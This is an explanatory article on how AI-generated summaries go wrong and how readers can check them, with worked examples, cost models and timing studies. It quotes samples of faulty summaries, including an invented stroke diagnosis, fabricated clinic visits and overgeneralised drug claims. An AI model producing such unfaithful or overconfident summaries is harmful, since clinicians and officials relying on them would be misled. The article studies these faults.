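# Reliability of AI-generated summaries and how to judge them without redoing the work

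## What can go wrong in a summary and what checking it involves

An AI-generated summary is a short text that a language model, a program trained to predict text, produces from a longer document. People now read these summaries instead of reports, meeting records, research papers and news articles. Hospitals are building them into the software doctors use to read patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists Epic's chart summaries, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero as examples. Most people read a summary because they don't have time to read the document, so they have little chance of noticing where the summary departs from it.

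A summary's source is the document it condenses. A claim is a single statement in the summary that a reader can check separately against the source. A claim is faithful if the source supports it.

### How a language model produces a summary

The model receives the source with an instruction to summarise it, and generates the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the source and the words so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and repeats the step. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, write the average log-probability of a summary *S*, made of *T* tokens, given a source *X*, as

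$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

where $s_t$ is the token at position *t* and $s_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The value is high when each word is the sort of word that the model would predict at that point. Support in the source makes a word predictable, but so does mere familiarity. Hospital discharge notes often end with a follow-up appointment, so a sentence about a follow-up appointment can score well whether or not a doctor arranged one.

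Karkehabadi and colleagues tested how well likelihood alone reveals a missing fact. They took 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, where one summary in each pair contained a given fact and the other lacked it, and ranked them by likelihood. Four models scored between 0.58 and 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The evidence is narrow, because the models were small and the test covered only missing facts, but it agrees with an older observation about training. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, pointed out that training a system to reproduce human-written summaries word by word does not necessarily reward it for being faithful. Given a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one of their systems wrongly described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former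 mayor, and another invented a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". All the summaries were fluent and on topic. Those systems are obsolete, and current models seldom make such obvious errors. But models still write fluently by default, so a reader can learn little from fluency about whether a claim is faithful.

### The kinds of error

The following passage is invented.

> In March 2025 the town of Eastmere replaced the street lamps in 12 of its 40 streets with dimmer LED lamps, to save electricity. Over the next six months electricity use in those streets was 44 per cent lower than a year earlier. Residents there reported 31 burglaries, against 33 the year before. Two pedestrians fell on a dark stretch of Mill Lane, and one broke a hip. The town's engineer noted that the trial had covered only the summer, when nights are short, and advised a second trial in winter before any decision on the other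 28 streets.

So is this flawed summary of it:

> Burglaries fell in 12 Eastmere streets after the town fitted new lamps. Dimmer LED lamps reduce electricity use by 44 per cent, and residents have welcomed the softer light. The town's engineer advised fitting the lamps in the other 28 streets.

The last sentence contradicts the source, since the engineer advised holding a second trial and not deciding yet. Real contradictions are often this small. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had emergency doctors compare summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model, with the notes behind them. One summary listed a bedside examination as positive when the note recorded it as negative. In a test case from *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, the article credits B.B. King with 30 Grammy nominations, but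 the summary calls him a 15-time winner.

The residents who welcomed the softer light are an addition, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts them. Williams and colleagues found summaries that included follow-up visits to rheumatology and neurology that the notes never mentioned. The most common additions in their sample were plausible text that GPT-4 had put where the hospital had blanked out parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy. In the worst case, it supplied "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" for a patient whose diagnosis was migraine.

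Unsupported claims in a summary either contradict the source or add information that isn't in it. Researchers often call both kinds hallucinations, "intrinsic" for contradictions and "extrinsic" for additions, but usage varies. Williams and colleagues, for example, count only additions as hallucinations and count contradictions separately as inaccuracies, so their hallucination rate can't be compared directly with one that covers both.

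The sentence about electricity is an overgeneralisation, a claim broader or firmer than the source allows. It turns a result from 12 streets in one summer into a general fact about LED lamps. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three forms of this error: a finding about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result moves into the present tense, or a description becomes a recommendation. One of their original texts reported that weekly dulaglutide, at two stated doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin, two other diabetes drugs. In the summary, this became "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. Their coding is strict enough to count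 a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase", which many readers would accept, so their totals mix mild cases with ones that could mislead a prescriber. They suspect, but did not test, that training on human ratings contributes to the problem, because raters may prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

The opening sentence is faithful to the source, since burglaries did fall from 33 to 31, but it turns a trial about electricity into a story about crime. This is misplaced emphasis, where the order, prominence or tone of accurate claims leaves an impression that the source would not. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two summaries of the same news article. The human-written one reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the machine-written one says a "growing scandal" has hit the country.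 They regard both as compatible with the facts, though "growing" is arguably a separate claim that needs support.

Emphasis is hard to measure. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had a model label each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral and counted the mismatches. They also counted summaries that resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. This second count flags a summary of a product review that keeps the opening praise and omits the complaint at the end, but it also flags a good summary of a text that puts its main point first.

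Finally, the summary doesn't mention that a pedestrian broke a hip. An omission is something in the source that the reader needed but the summary leaves out, so what counts as one depends on the reader. An accountant costing the electricity wouldn't need to know about the injury, but a councillor responsible for the pavements would. The summary also leaves out the engineer's remark about short summer nights, and this omission is part of why the electricity claim is too broad. Omissions and overgeneralisations often occur together because dropping a qualification is the easiest way to strengthen a claim.

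### Faithful and true

A claim can be faithful to its source and still be false. If Eastmere's 44 per cent came from a misread meter, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful to the report but wrong about the town. A true claim can also be unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the source contains the sentence "water has a smell", so a summary claiming that water is odourless is unfaithful, although the claim is true. Comparing a summary with its source can establish only whether the summary is faithful. Whether to believe the source is a separate question that a reader of the full document would also face.

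Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true facts that are not in its source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they improve the summary. One system they tested correctly gave 2016 as the year of the London election, which the article did not state. Bao and colleagues created a "benign" category for these additions. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) count any fact that the source does not support as an error, even if it is true. This stricter rule seems better for someone deciding whether to rely on a summary, because they would have to look beyond the source to find out which additions are true. Maynez and colleagues also found that over 90 per cent of the additions in their 2020 summaries were wrong.

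Even specialists agree less about borderline summaries. Most of the annotators in a study by Bao and colleagues were experts in detecting hallucinations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.75 on summaries that were plainly faithful or plainly bad, but 0.58 when "questionable" was counted as a separate class.

### The two directions of checking

Suppose the Eastmere passage comes from a 12,000-word report on the lighting trial. A town councillor who must vote on the other 28 streets has a 300-word summary of it containing 20 claims. She can do a full check by reading the whole report and comparing the summary with it, or a targeted check by reading only the passages said to support the claims.

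To make a targeted check, the councillor takes a claim from the summary, finds the passage in the source that bears on it and compares the two. Finding the passage can be the harder part, because current models rephrase so freely that a search for the same words often fails. Bao and colleagues had to build their annotators a tool that highlighted source sentences close in meaning to a selected part of the summary. Once the councillor finds the engineer's paragraph, she can easily see that the summary contradicts it. The claim about contented residents is harder to check because the source has no passage about them. Unless the summary cites a passage for each claim, she can reject this one only after satisfying herself that nothing in the 12,000 words supports it. She can spot an overgeneralisation if the source states the limits of a finding beside the finding. But if the remark about summer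 nights is thirty pages away, in a section on methods, the passage on electricity will look like adequate support.

None of this would show that the summary left out the broken hip because, as Karkehabadi and colleagues put it, missing information leaves no stretch of output to inspect. To find omissions, the councillor has to work from the source to the summary. Lin and colleagues ask two questions about each sentence of the source, whether it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. An omission is a salient sentence that the summary doesn't cover. Salience is the harder judgement because the summary has room for only 2.5 per cent of the report's words, so nearly everything is left out, and most of it should be. Coverage can also be hard to judge. When Lin and colleagues asked two doctors how far hospital summaries reflected each of 300 sentences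 from patients' notes, the doctors' agreement was 0.65 on a scale like the one above.

Checking a summary for omissions takes much more reading than checking that its statements are supported. If the councillor reads a 100-word passage for each of the 20 look-ups, she reads at most 2,000 words of the report, and anything the summary left out may be in the other 10,000. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did both checks in full on 450 GPT-4 notes of doctors' consultations. Pairs of doctors looked for support in the transcripts for 12,999 sentences of the notes, then went through 49,590 sentences of transcript to see what the notes should have contained. The second check covered almost four times as many sentences, even though the consultations were short. The difference in length is larger for the councillor,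 whose report is 40 times as long as her summary. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for errors in summaries of conversations, models likewise look for most errors sentence by sentence in the summary, and for missed content turn by turn in the conversation.

Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. A reader who checks only the claims in a summary may therefore be checking for hallucinations, the rarer fault.

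### One summary and the system that wrote it

The councillor wants to know about the summary on her desk. Most published figures describe systems. Ravichander and colleagues define both quantities. They split a summary *y* into its set of separate claims, $P_y$, and compute the share that the source does not support:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p \in P_y} \mathbb{1}[\,p \text{ is not supported}\,]$$

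The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for an unsupported claim and 0 for any other. The system's score is the average of *f* over many summaries. The short Eastmere summary contains about five claims: the new lamps, the fall in burglaries, the electricity, the residents and the engineer's advice. Three of them are unsupported if the overgeneralisation counts, so *f* is 0.6. Omitting the broken hip does not affect *f*, and a summary could score a perfect 0 while leaving out everything that mattered.

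An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose a system has a score of 0.02, meaning that one claim in 50 is unsupported, and each of its summaries has 20 claims. If errors fall independently, the chance that a summary has none is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent, so about one summary in three contains at least one error. But a system that writes 19 clean summaries and then one with eight unsupported claims would also score 0.02. The councillor has a one in three chance of getting a summary with errors from the first system, and a one in 20 chance of getting a much worse one from the second. Checking her summary would tell her whether it contains errors, but almost nothing about the next one.

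### Four views of what a reader can do

The councillor has four options, and each has its defenders. She can assume that checking a summary takes at least as much work as reading the report, and read the report herself whenever an error would matter. She can demand a summary that ties every claim to a passage, and do only a targeted check. She can leave the comparison to a checker, which is a program or model that scores a summary or its claims against the source. The checker may be a general language model prompted for the job, known as a judge model. Or she can trust the system on its measured record without testing it herself.

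Her choice depends on how often current summaries are wrong, whether readers notice the errors when they look for them, and whether automatic checkers detect the errors readers miss.

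## The view that checking costs as much as doing the work

If the councillor fully checks her summary of the lighting report, she does most of the work that she wanted the summary to spare her. Language models can write a summary quickly, but a full check still requires someone to read the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds to summarise a simulated patient record, while clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read and absorb one. A faster model would not reduce the time a person needs to read the whole record and compare the summary with it.

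Suppose the councillor reads 240 words a minute, so the 12,000-word report takes her 50 minutes. Writing her own notes would take another 20 minutes, and comparing a finished summary with the report would take another 10. (These figures, like the town, are invented.) Doing the job herself would then take 70 minutes, and a full check would take 60. After the check she would also know the report, so she would have little further use for the summary.

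### Why checking stays expensive

In *LLM's Verification Problem*, Yang (2026) sorts tasks by whether checking an answer takes less work than producing one. Programmers can run code, mathematicians can put a proof through software that tests each step, and anyone can click a link to see whether the page exists. But checking a translation more or less requires translating the passage again. Yang's other example of a task that is hard to check is a model pulling one number out of an irregular table in each of a million PDF files. To confirm any of those numbers, someone has to repeat the whole task of opening the file, finding the table and reading off the figure.

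Yang doesn't discuss summaries, which can be quick or slow to check depending on what the reader is looking for. Checking one claim can be almost as quick as clicking a link, but finding omissions takes a full reading, and in that respect summaries are like translations. Even in the PDF example, the check is slow only because the model returns a number without its location. If the model also gave the page and row, the check would take seconds. Citing a passage for every claim in a summary is meant to make checking similarly quick.

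Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, expresses the cost of checking as a lower bound on human effort:

$$H_{\text{verify}} \ge c_v \cdot E$$

*E* is the size of the task, counted in separate decisions, and $c_v$ is the checking effort per decision. A better model lowers $c_v$, but as long as it stays above zero, doubling the task doubles the checking. Liang concedes that this follows almost directly from his assumption that a person must inspect some fraction of the output, and he allows that automatic tests could remove that need. The bound is too low for a full check of a summary, because the effort grows with the source as well as the output. A 24,000-word report would take the councillor about twice as long to check against, even if the summary stayed at 300 words.

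In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to a whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result can't fall with it, because verification takes human time and experience. The range of work machines can do therefore increasingly exceeds what people can afford to check, a difference Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap.

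Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones by whether automation is cheap and whether verification is affordable. Summaries of long documents that nobody has time to read seem to belong in their "runaway risk zone", where automation is cheap and verification isn't affordable. A firm in this zone gains by using unchecked output, while other people bear much of the harm from its errors. They also expect fewer people to be able to check work over time, because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it. An office whose junior staff no longer read reports will later have fewer people who can tell a good summary from a bad one.

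This argument is theoretical, and the gap widens because of the shapes Catalini and colleagues give the two cost curves. The verification curve is the more doubtful one. They recommend investing in tools that let a person check more in the same time, so even on their account the cost of verification isn't fixed.

### When a full check is worth its price

An expensive check can still be worthwhile if bad summaries are common or mistakes are costly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put these considerations into one model. A worker chooses a probability *d* of handing a task to an AI system and an effort *s*, between 0 and 1, to spend on checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. The task succeeds with probability

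$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

where $p_w$ is her own chance of success, $p_a$ is the AI system's, and $\phi(s)$ is her detection rate at effort *s*. The terms cover, in order, work that she does herself, work that the AI system gets right, and work that it gets wrong but she catches and redoes correctly. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost}(d,s) = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big[\,C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\,\big]$$

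where $C_w$ is the cost of doing the task, $C_a$ the cost of running the AI system and $C_v(s)$ the cost of checking. A success is worth *b* to her and a failure costs her $\ell$, so she picks *d* and *s* to maximise

$$U = b\,p - \ell\,(1-p) - \text{cost}$$

Collecting the terms that depend on checking gives what Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus:

$$\Phi(s) = (1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) - C_v(s)$$

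The term in square brackets is the value of redoing a failed task, which is the stake $b+\ell$ times her chance of getting it right, minus the labour. She gains this value only when the AI system has failed and she notices, but she spends effort on the check every time. If the surplus is negative at every level of effort, she shouldn't check the work she delegates. A more reliable AI system lowers the surplus because the same check finds fewer errors.

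The councillor's case shows how this works in minutes. Doing the task costs her 70, a full check costs 60 and the summary is free. Her own notes would be sound with probability 0.95, and a full check would reveal a bad summary with probability 0.9. Her stake is 300, meaning that she would give up five hours to turn a failure into a success. Let *q* be the chance that the summary is bad, in the sense that it would mislead her on the vote. To keep the arithmetic short, she either makes a full check or none. Leaving out the constant $\ell$, which lowers every option equally, her options are worth:

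- reading the report herself: 300 × 0.95 − 70 = 215
- trusting the summary: 300 × (1 − *q*) = 300 − 300*q*
- a full check: 300 × (1 − *q* + 0.9 × 0.95*q*) − 60 − 0.9 × 70*q* = 240 − 106.5*q*

Trusting the summary beats reading the report when 300 − 300*q* is more than 215, that is, when *q* is below about 28 per cent. A full check beats reading the report only if *q* is below 23 per cent, and beats trusting the summary only if *q* is above 31 per cent. No value of *q* meets both conditions, so checking is never her best choice. She should trust the summary if the chance of a bad one is below about 28 per cent and read the report if it is higher.

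This result is the most exact form of the first view, and it can hold even when checking costs less than doing the work. At this stake, a check that costs six-sevenths as much as the work is already too expensive.

### Why behaviour jumps

The councillor spends no time on the report when *q* is 28 per cent, and 70 minutes when it is 29 per cent. This jump occurs because, for any fixed level of checking, *U* is a straight line in *d*, so it is highest when she delegates either everything or nothing. When a small change in the AI system or in her own skill changes the slope from positive to negative, her best choice moves from one extreme to the other. Huang and colleagues show that this holds for other formulas for detection and cost, provided that extra checking effort brings diminishing returns and rising costs.

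The jump from reading the reports to trusting the summaries can hurt an employer. Suppose a council officer has the councillor's values, but his employer, the council, has a stake of 600 minutes and counts his time in full. When 30 per cent of summaries are bad, the officer reads the reports himself, and his work is worth 600 × 0.95 − 70 = 500 minutes to the council. When the share of bad summaries falls to 25 per cent, the officer does better by trusting them, but the value to the council falls to 600 × 0.75 = 450 minutes. The better summaries leave the council worse off, even though the officer is neither lazy nor mistaken about the error rate. Huang and colleagues derive this kind of loss more generally for workers who are poor at detecting errors. Workers who are good at detecting errors can become more valuable to their employers with AI than without it.

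### How the answer changes with the stake

Repeating the councillor's arithmetic with other stakes gives these ranges for the chance of a bad summary.

| Stake in minutes | Trust the summary | Make a full check | Read the report herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | below 63% | never | above 63% |
| 300 | below 28% | never | above 28% |
| 600 | below 13% | 13% to 27% | above 27% |
| 3,600 | below 2% | 2% to 32% | above 32% |

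A full check becomes the best choice for some values of *q* once the stake passes about 362 minutes. This is consistent with the view, because the check improves the result but saves little or no time. At a stake of 600 minutes and a *q* of 20 per cent, the councillor spends an average of 72.6 minutes checking and, where necessary, redoing the work, compared with 70 minutes doing it herself. Her chance of success rises from 95 to about 97 per cent, because she now fails only if the summary is bad and she also makes a mistake.

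Two of the assumptions matter a lot. One is that a worker who finds an error starts from scratch. A councillor who has just read the report would instead correct the bad sentence. If this takes her 5 minutes instead of 70, a full check is best at the original stake of 300 whenever *q* is between about 24 and 52 per cent. Huang and colleagues consider partial redoing as an extension and report that the sharp transitions remain, but the conclusion that she should never check no longer holds.

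The detection rate of 0.9, by contrast, favors checking. Reviewers do miss errors, and if she notices only half of the bad summaries, checking is again never best at a stake of 600. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make checking less worthwhile.

### Timings of drafted messages

Most studies that time people working with AI-generated text involve replies to patients' messages, which the AI drafts and a clinician edits or ignores. These studies are relevant to how much work checking takes, but they don't involve summaries.

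Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) reported an analysis of 146,000 patient-portal conversations and said that physicians "may spend more time editing responses than it would take to write them". In the study behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) inferred the editing by comparing texts, without timing any physicians. They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested the drafts on 700 cases, each with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing any draft. A small judge model checked the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Anything the draft lacked counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and any surplus counted as a deletion.

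By this measure, the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes that clinicians cover, would reduce editing by 26 per cent. The reduction was similar, at 24 per cent, when Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Competent clinicians evidently write very different replies to the same message, so a sound draft in someone else's style scores as mostly wrong. A busy doctor might simply send such a draft. The study shows that the drafts differ from what a given doctor would have written, which is weak evidence about how long the doctor would spend on them.

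The claim about lost time rests on the judgement of Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author. He told Dartmouth that a physician who must change 75 per cent of a message may be better off starting over, and guessed that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30 per cent. He also said colleagues had told him that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on short messages. Dartmouth lists actual editing time as a subject for future work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a trade report, noted that the release included no prospective measurement of clinicians' time.

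A New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025), timed the responses of 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024, using hospital software's logs of each user's actions. Clinicians who started from a draft responded about 7 per cent faster. The median was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But clinicians started from the draft in only 19.4 per cent of the cases where they saw one, and presumably chose the better drafts, so the 24-second difference may overstate the time a typical draft would save.

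Rejected drafts take time too. Clinicians passed over about four drafts for every one they used, so glancing at each rejected draft for six seconds would cancel the time saved. The time lost may be greater. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135 per cent to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs how often clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. The system also produced drafts for messages that nobody answered, which were 80 per cent of the total.

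Other hospitals saw the same pattern. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that clinicians at a Dutch hospital wrote faster when they used a draft but spent longer reading before they acted. Total time was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found no change in reading, writing or total reply time over a five-week pilot, though the clinicians reported less strain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and describes the measured time savings as inconsistent.

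Most of these systems date from 2023 and 2024, and better drafts would need fewer edits. Clinicians would still have to read them, and in the Dutch study the extra reading offset the time they saved on writing. A patient's message is also short and the clinician has to read it either way, whereas the source of a summary is long and the reader hopes to skip it. A reader who fully checks a summary should therefore save a smaller share of the work than a clinician who checks a drafted reply, and a reader who skips the check should save a much larger share.

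### Timings of summaries

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with summaries, in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight heart failure patients. For some patients they had only the hospital record, and for others they also had an AI-generated summary that cited the underlying notes. They took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.46). Their accuracy was about the same, at 87 and 88 per cent. Practice made far more difference, cutting their time from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last.

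The physicians with access to a summary answered 69.5 per cent of the questions from it alone, and the more they did so, the faster they finished. This correlation may partly reflect summaries that happened to contain the answers. But it is what we would expect if the first view is right, because physicians who answer from the summary alone aren't checking it against the record. Their accuracy didn't suffer, which suggests these summaries were good enough to trust for these questions.

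Results from routine use are similar in size. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* studied 17 providers in outpatient clinics. The time they spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds after they received a summarising tool. The study compared the months before and after without a control group, so other changes in the clinics could account for the 18-second drop. The slowest providers had the largest reductions, but unusually slow people tend to be closer to the average when measured again, even without a tool. The times also don't show how much checking the providers did.

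*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, an earlier study from 2013, found much larger savings. Clinicians got key facts from computer-generated summaries in about half the time they needed to search the record. One patient's 8,190-word record became a summary of about 300 words, a ratio close to the councillor's. The system assembled its text from data about the patient and could be only as accurate as that data. Its readers had less reason to check for invented facts than readers of a language model's summary do now.

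Two findings on medical documents give a closer idea of how much time a careful review takes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient reports in 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8 per cent of the content, but reported no significant time savings. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox" because the physicians were responsible for the reports and had to verify all of them, however good they were. These results are three people's impressions, and nobody timed the reviews. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. In practice, a doctor can check much of such a note from memory because she has just taken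 part in the conversation, whereas the councillor has no memory of the report to check against.

None of these studies compared the time it takes to check a summary fully with the time it takes to write one. They show that people who remain responsible for a text save little time by having AI draft it, and that readers of summaries save time mainly when they don't go back to the source. Both findings fit the view, but neither tests the councillor's comparison of 60 minutes with 70.

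### Low stakes and unread documents

Many people use summaries when little depends on them, for example to decide whether to open an article. In the model, trusting the summary is already the better choice at a stake of 120 minutes unless the chance that it is bad exceeds 63 per cent, and few people would give up two hours to avoid being misled about an article. People who hold this view can accept that, since they recommend reading the source only when an error would matter. But a reader may not know what is at stake until she has read the document. The councillor might have treated the lighting report as routine because its summary didn't mention the broken hip.

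A stronger reply is that many readers of reports and articles wouldn't have read the source at all, and others would have read only part of it. Verma and colleagues note that a patient's record can hold hundreds or thousands of notes, and that clinicians admitting a heart failure patient usually look at a selection, such as recent discharge summaries and cardiology notes.

Huang and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that the worker would have found worth doing by hand, but one can extend the arithmetic to other tasks. Suppose a second councillor also has a stake of 300 minutes, with a gain of 60 from a sound summary and a loss of 240 from a bad one. Reading the report herself would be worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 240 − 70, which is −25, so without a summary she leaves it unread. Trusting a summary is worth 60 − 300*q*, which is positive if *q* is below 20 per cent, but a full check is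 never worthwhile for her.

So the reply succeeds, but under a stricter condition than its defenders might expect. The first councillor could tolerate a 28 per cent chance of a bad summary because trusting it saved her 70 minutes. The second was never going to read the report, so the summary saves her no time, and she risks voting on a false belief when she would otherwise have known that she was uninformed. Being uninformed may also do harm, which this arithmetic sets at zero, and counting that harm would make her more willing to trust the summary.

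The argument for the view also assumes that each summary has only one reader. If all 12 members of a committee need the lighting report, one of them can do a full check for everyone. In the model, 12 readers with a stake of 300 each are equivalent to one reader with a stake of 3,600. A full check is then the best choice whenever the chance of a bad summary is between 2 and 32 per cent. The committee spends 60 minutes on the check, plus the time to redo the summary if it is bad. If the members don't trust one another's checking and each does a full check, they spend 720 minutes in total, compared with 840 if each reads the report and writes their own notes.

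## The view that summaries can be made cheap to check

People who hold the second view blame the form of the summary. The councillor's summary doesn't show where its claims come from, so she has to read the whole report to check them, which takes 60 minutes. If each claim came with the passage it is based on, she could check the claims without reading the rest, and a 20-minute check may be worthwhile when a 60-minute one is not.

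### When checking is easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but very little time to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easiest when people agree on what a good answer is and can check any answer within seconds.

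Summaries do badly by this standard because a full check takes an hour and people disagree about what a summary should include. Wei remarks that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. But he also points out that preparation can make checking easier. For example, anyone with the answer key can mark a competition math problem. For a summary, the nearest thing to an answer key is a list of the passages that support its claims, which the model can supply as it writes.

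The law is about training models, so it doesn't show that readers will find summaries easy to check. If it is right, though, developers should find it easier to train models to cite passages well than to choose well what to include, because checking a citation is much quicker than checking whether a summary includes the right things.

### Links and quotations

A link can lead to a document, a page, a passage or a phrase. *SemanticCite* (2025), a paper on checking academic citations, criticizes most of them for pointing to a whole paper, which the reader then has to find and search for the relevant part. A summary of the lighting report that cited only "the lighting report" would save the councillor no work. Traceable Texts, an interface described in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026), is at the other extreme, linking phrases in an AI-generated summary to the corresponding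 phrases in the source.

Software can link a summary's claims to the source in two ways. The model can name a passage as it writes each claim, or a separate program can split the finished summary into claims and search the source for the best match to each. The search often fails. In *LongEval*, a study of how people judge long summaries, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) took 125 short pieces from summaries of science fiction stories, marked by hand the sentences that best supported each piece, and tested eight search methods on them. The best method placed the right sentence among its top three results 61 per cent of the time. The figure for BM25, a standard formula that favours passages sharing rare words with the query, was 38 per cent. Newer methods probably do better, but any search for similar text will also return a passage for a false claim.

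*Attribution Gradients* (2025) addresses this by splitting an AI-generated answer into claims and having a model extract passages from the cited papers that support or contradict each one. For the false claim about the Eastmere engineer, such a tool should find the passage where he advised holding a second trial. However, the model is instructed to exclude ambiguous or weak evidence, and readers need to see partial support to recognise an overgeneralisation.

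If a summary quotes its source verbatim, a program can also search the source for the exact words and reject any quotation that isn't there, so the reader only has to decide whether the words support the claim. If the Eastmere summary quoted the report as saying that electricity use "in those streets was 44 per cent lower", the councillor would see that the figure covers only the streets in the trial, but not that the trial ran only in summer, which the report says in another sentence. Quotations can also mislead when they are too short. A summary could quote "the other 28 streets" accurately and still make a false claim about what the engineer advised for them.

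Krishna and colleagues also tested whether pointing to the right passages helps people find errors. They altered 50 pieces of summaries by changing names or negating statements, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged the pieces with no highlights in the source, with highlights from the best search method, or with highlights placed by hand. Accuracy was 92 or 93 per cent in every case. The median time per piece was 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with automatic ones and 40 with hand-placed ones. The researchers concluded that highlights have almost no effect.

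But on the first five pieces of a summary, the median times were 116 seconds without highlights, 85 with automatic ones and 60 with hand-placed ones. Krishna and colleagues explain that the annotators needed less help finding things as they got to know the story. The councillor is trying to avoid getting to know the report, so the times for the first pieces fit her case better. At 60 seconds each, checking her 20 claims would take 20 minutes.

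A more recent experiment also found that passages save time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what its main finding was. The researchers had a model write plausible false answers, so that on average 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, and another saw only the three paragraphs that the search algorithm BM25 ranked highest. Correct judgements took an average of 46 seconds with the article and 33 with the paragraphs. Accuracy was 86 per cent with the article and 83 per cent with the paragraphs, a difference that chance could explain.

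People with the paragraphs caught about 81 per cent of the wrong answers, against 74 per cent for people with the article, but they also rejected about 16 per cent of the right answers, against 9 per cent. These rates are estimated from each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, given that 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. At a 16 per cent rejection rate, a reader checking a sound summary with 20 claims would wrongly doubt about three of them, and would have to search further or give them up. For answers that were lists or short summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with the paragraphs than with the article, although the difference wasn't statistically clear.

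### Marking doubtful text

Another aid directs the reader to the claims that most need checking. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* describes InkSync, a system that highlights AI-generated text that seems to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it, for example with a web search. In the Eastmere summary, this method should highlight the claim that residents welcomed the softer light. It could easily miss the false advice about the other 28 streets, because nearly all the words in that sentence come from the report.

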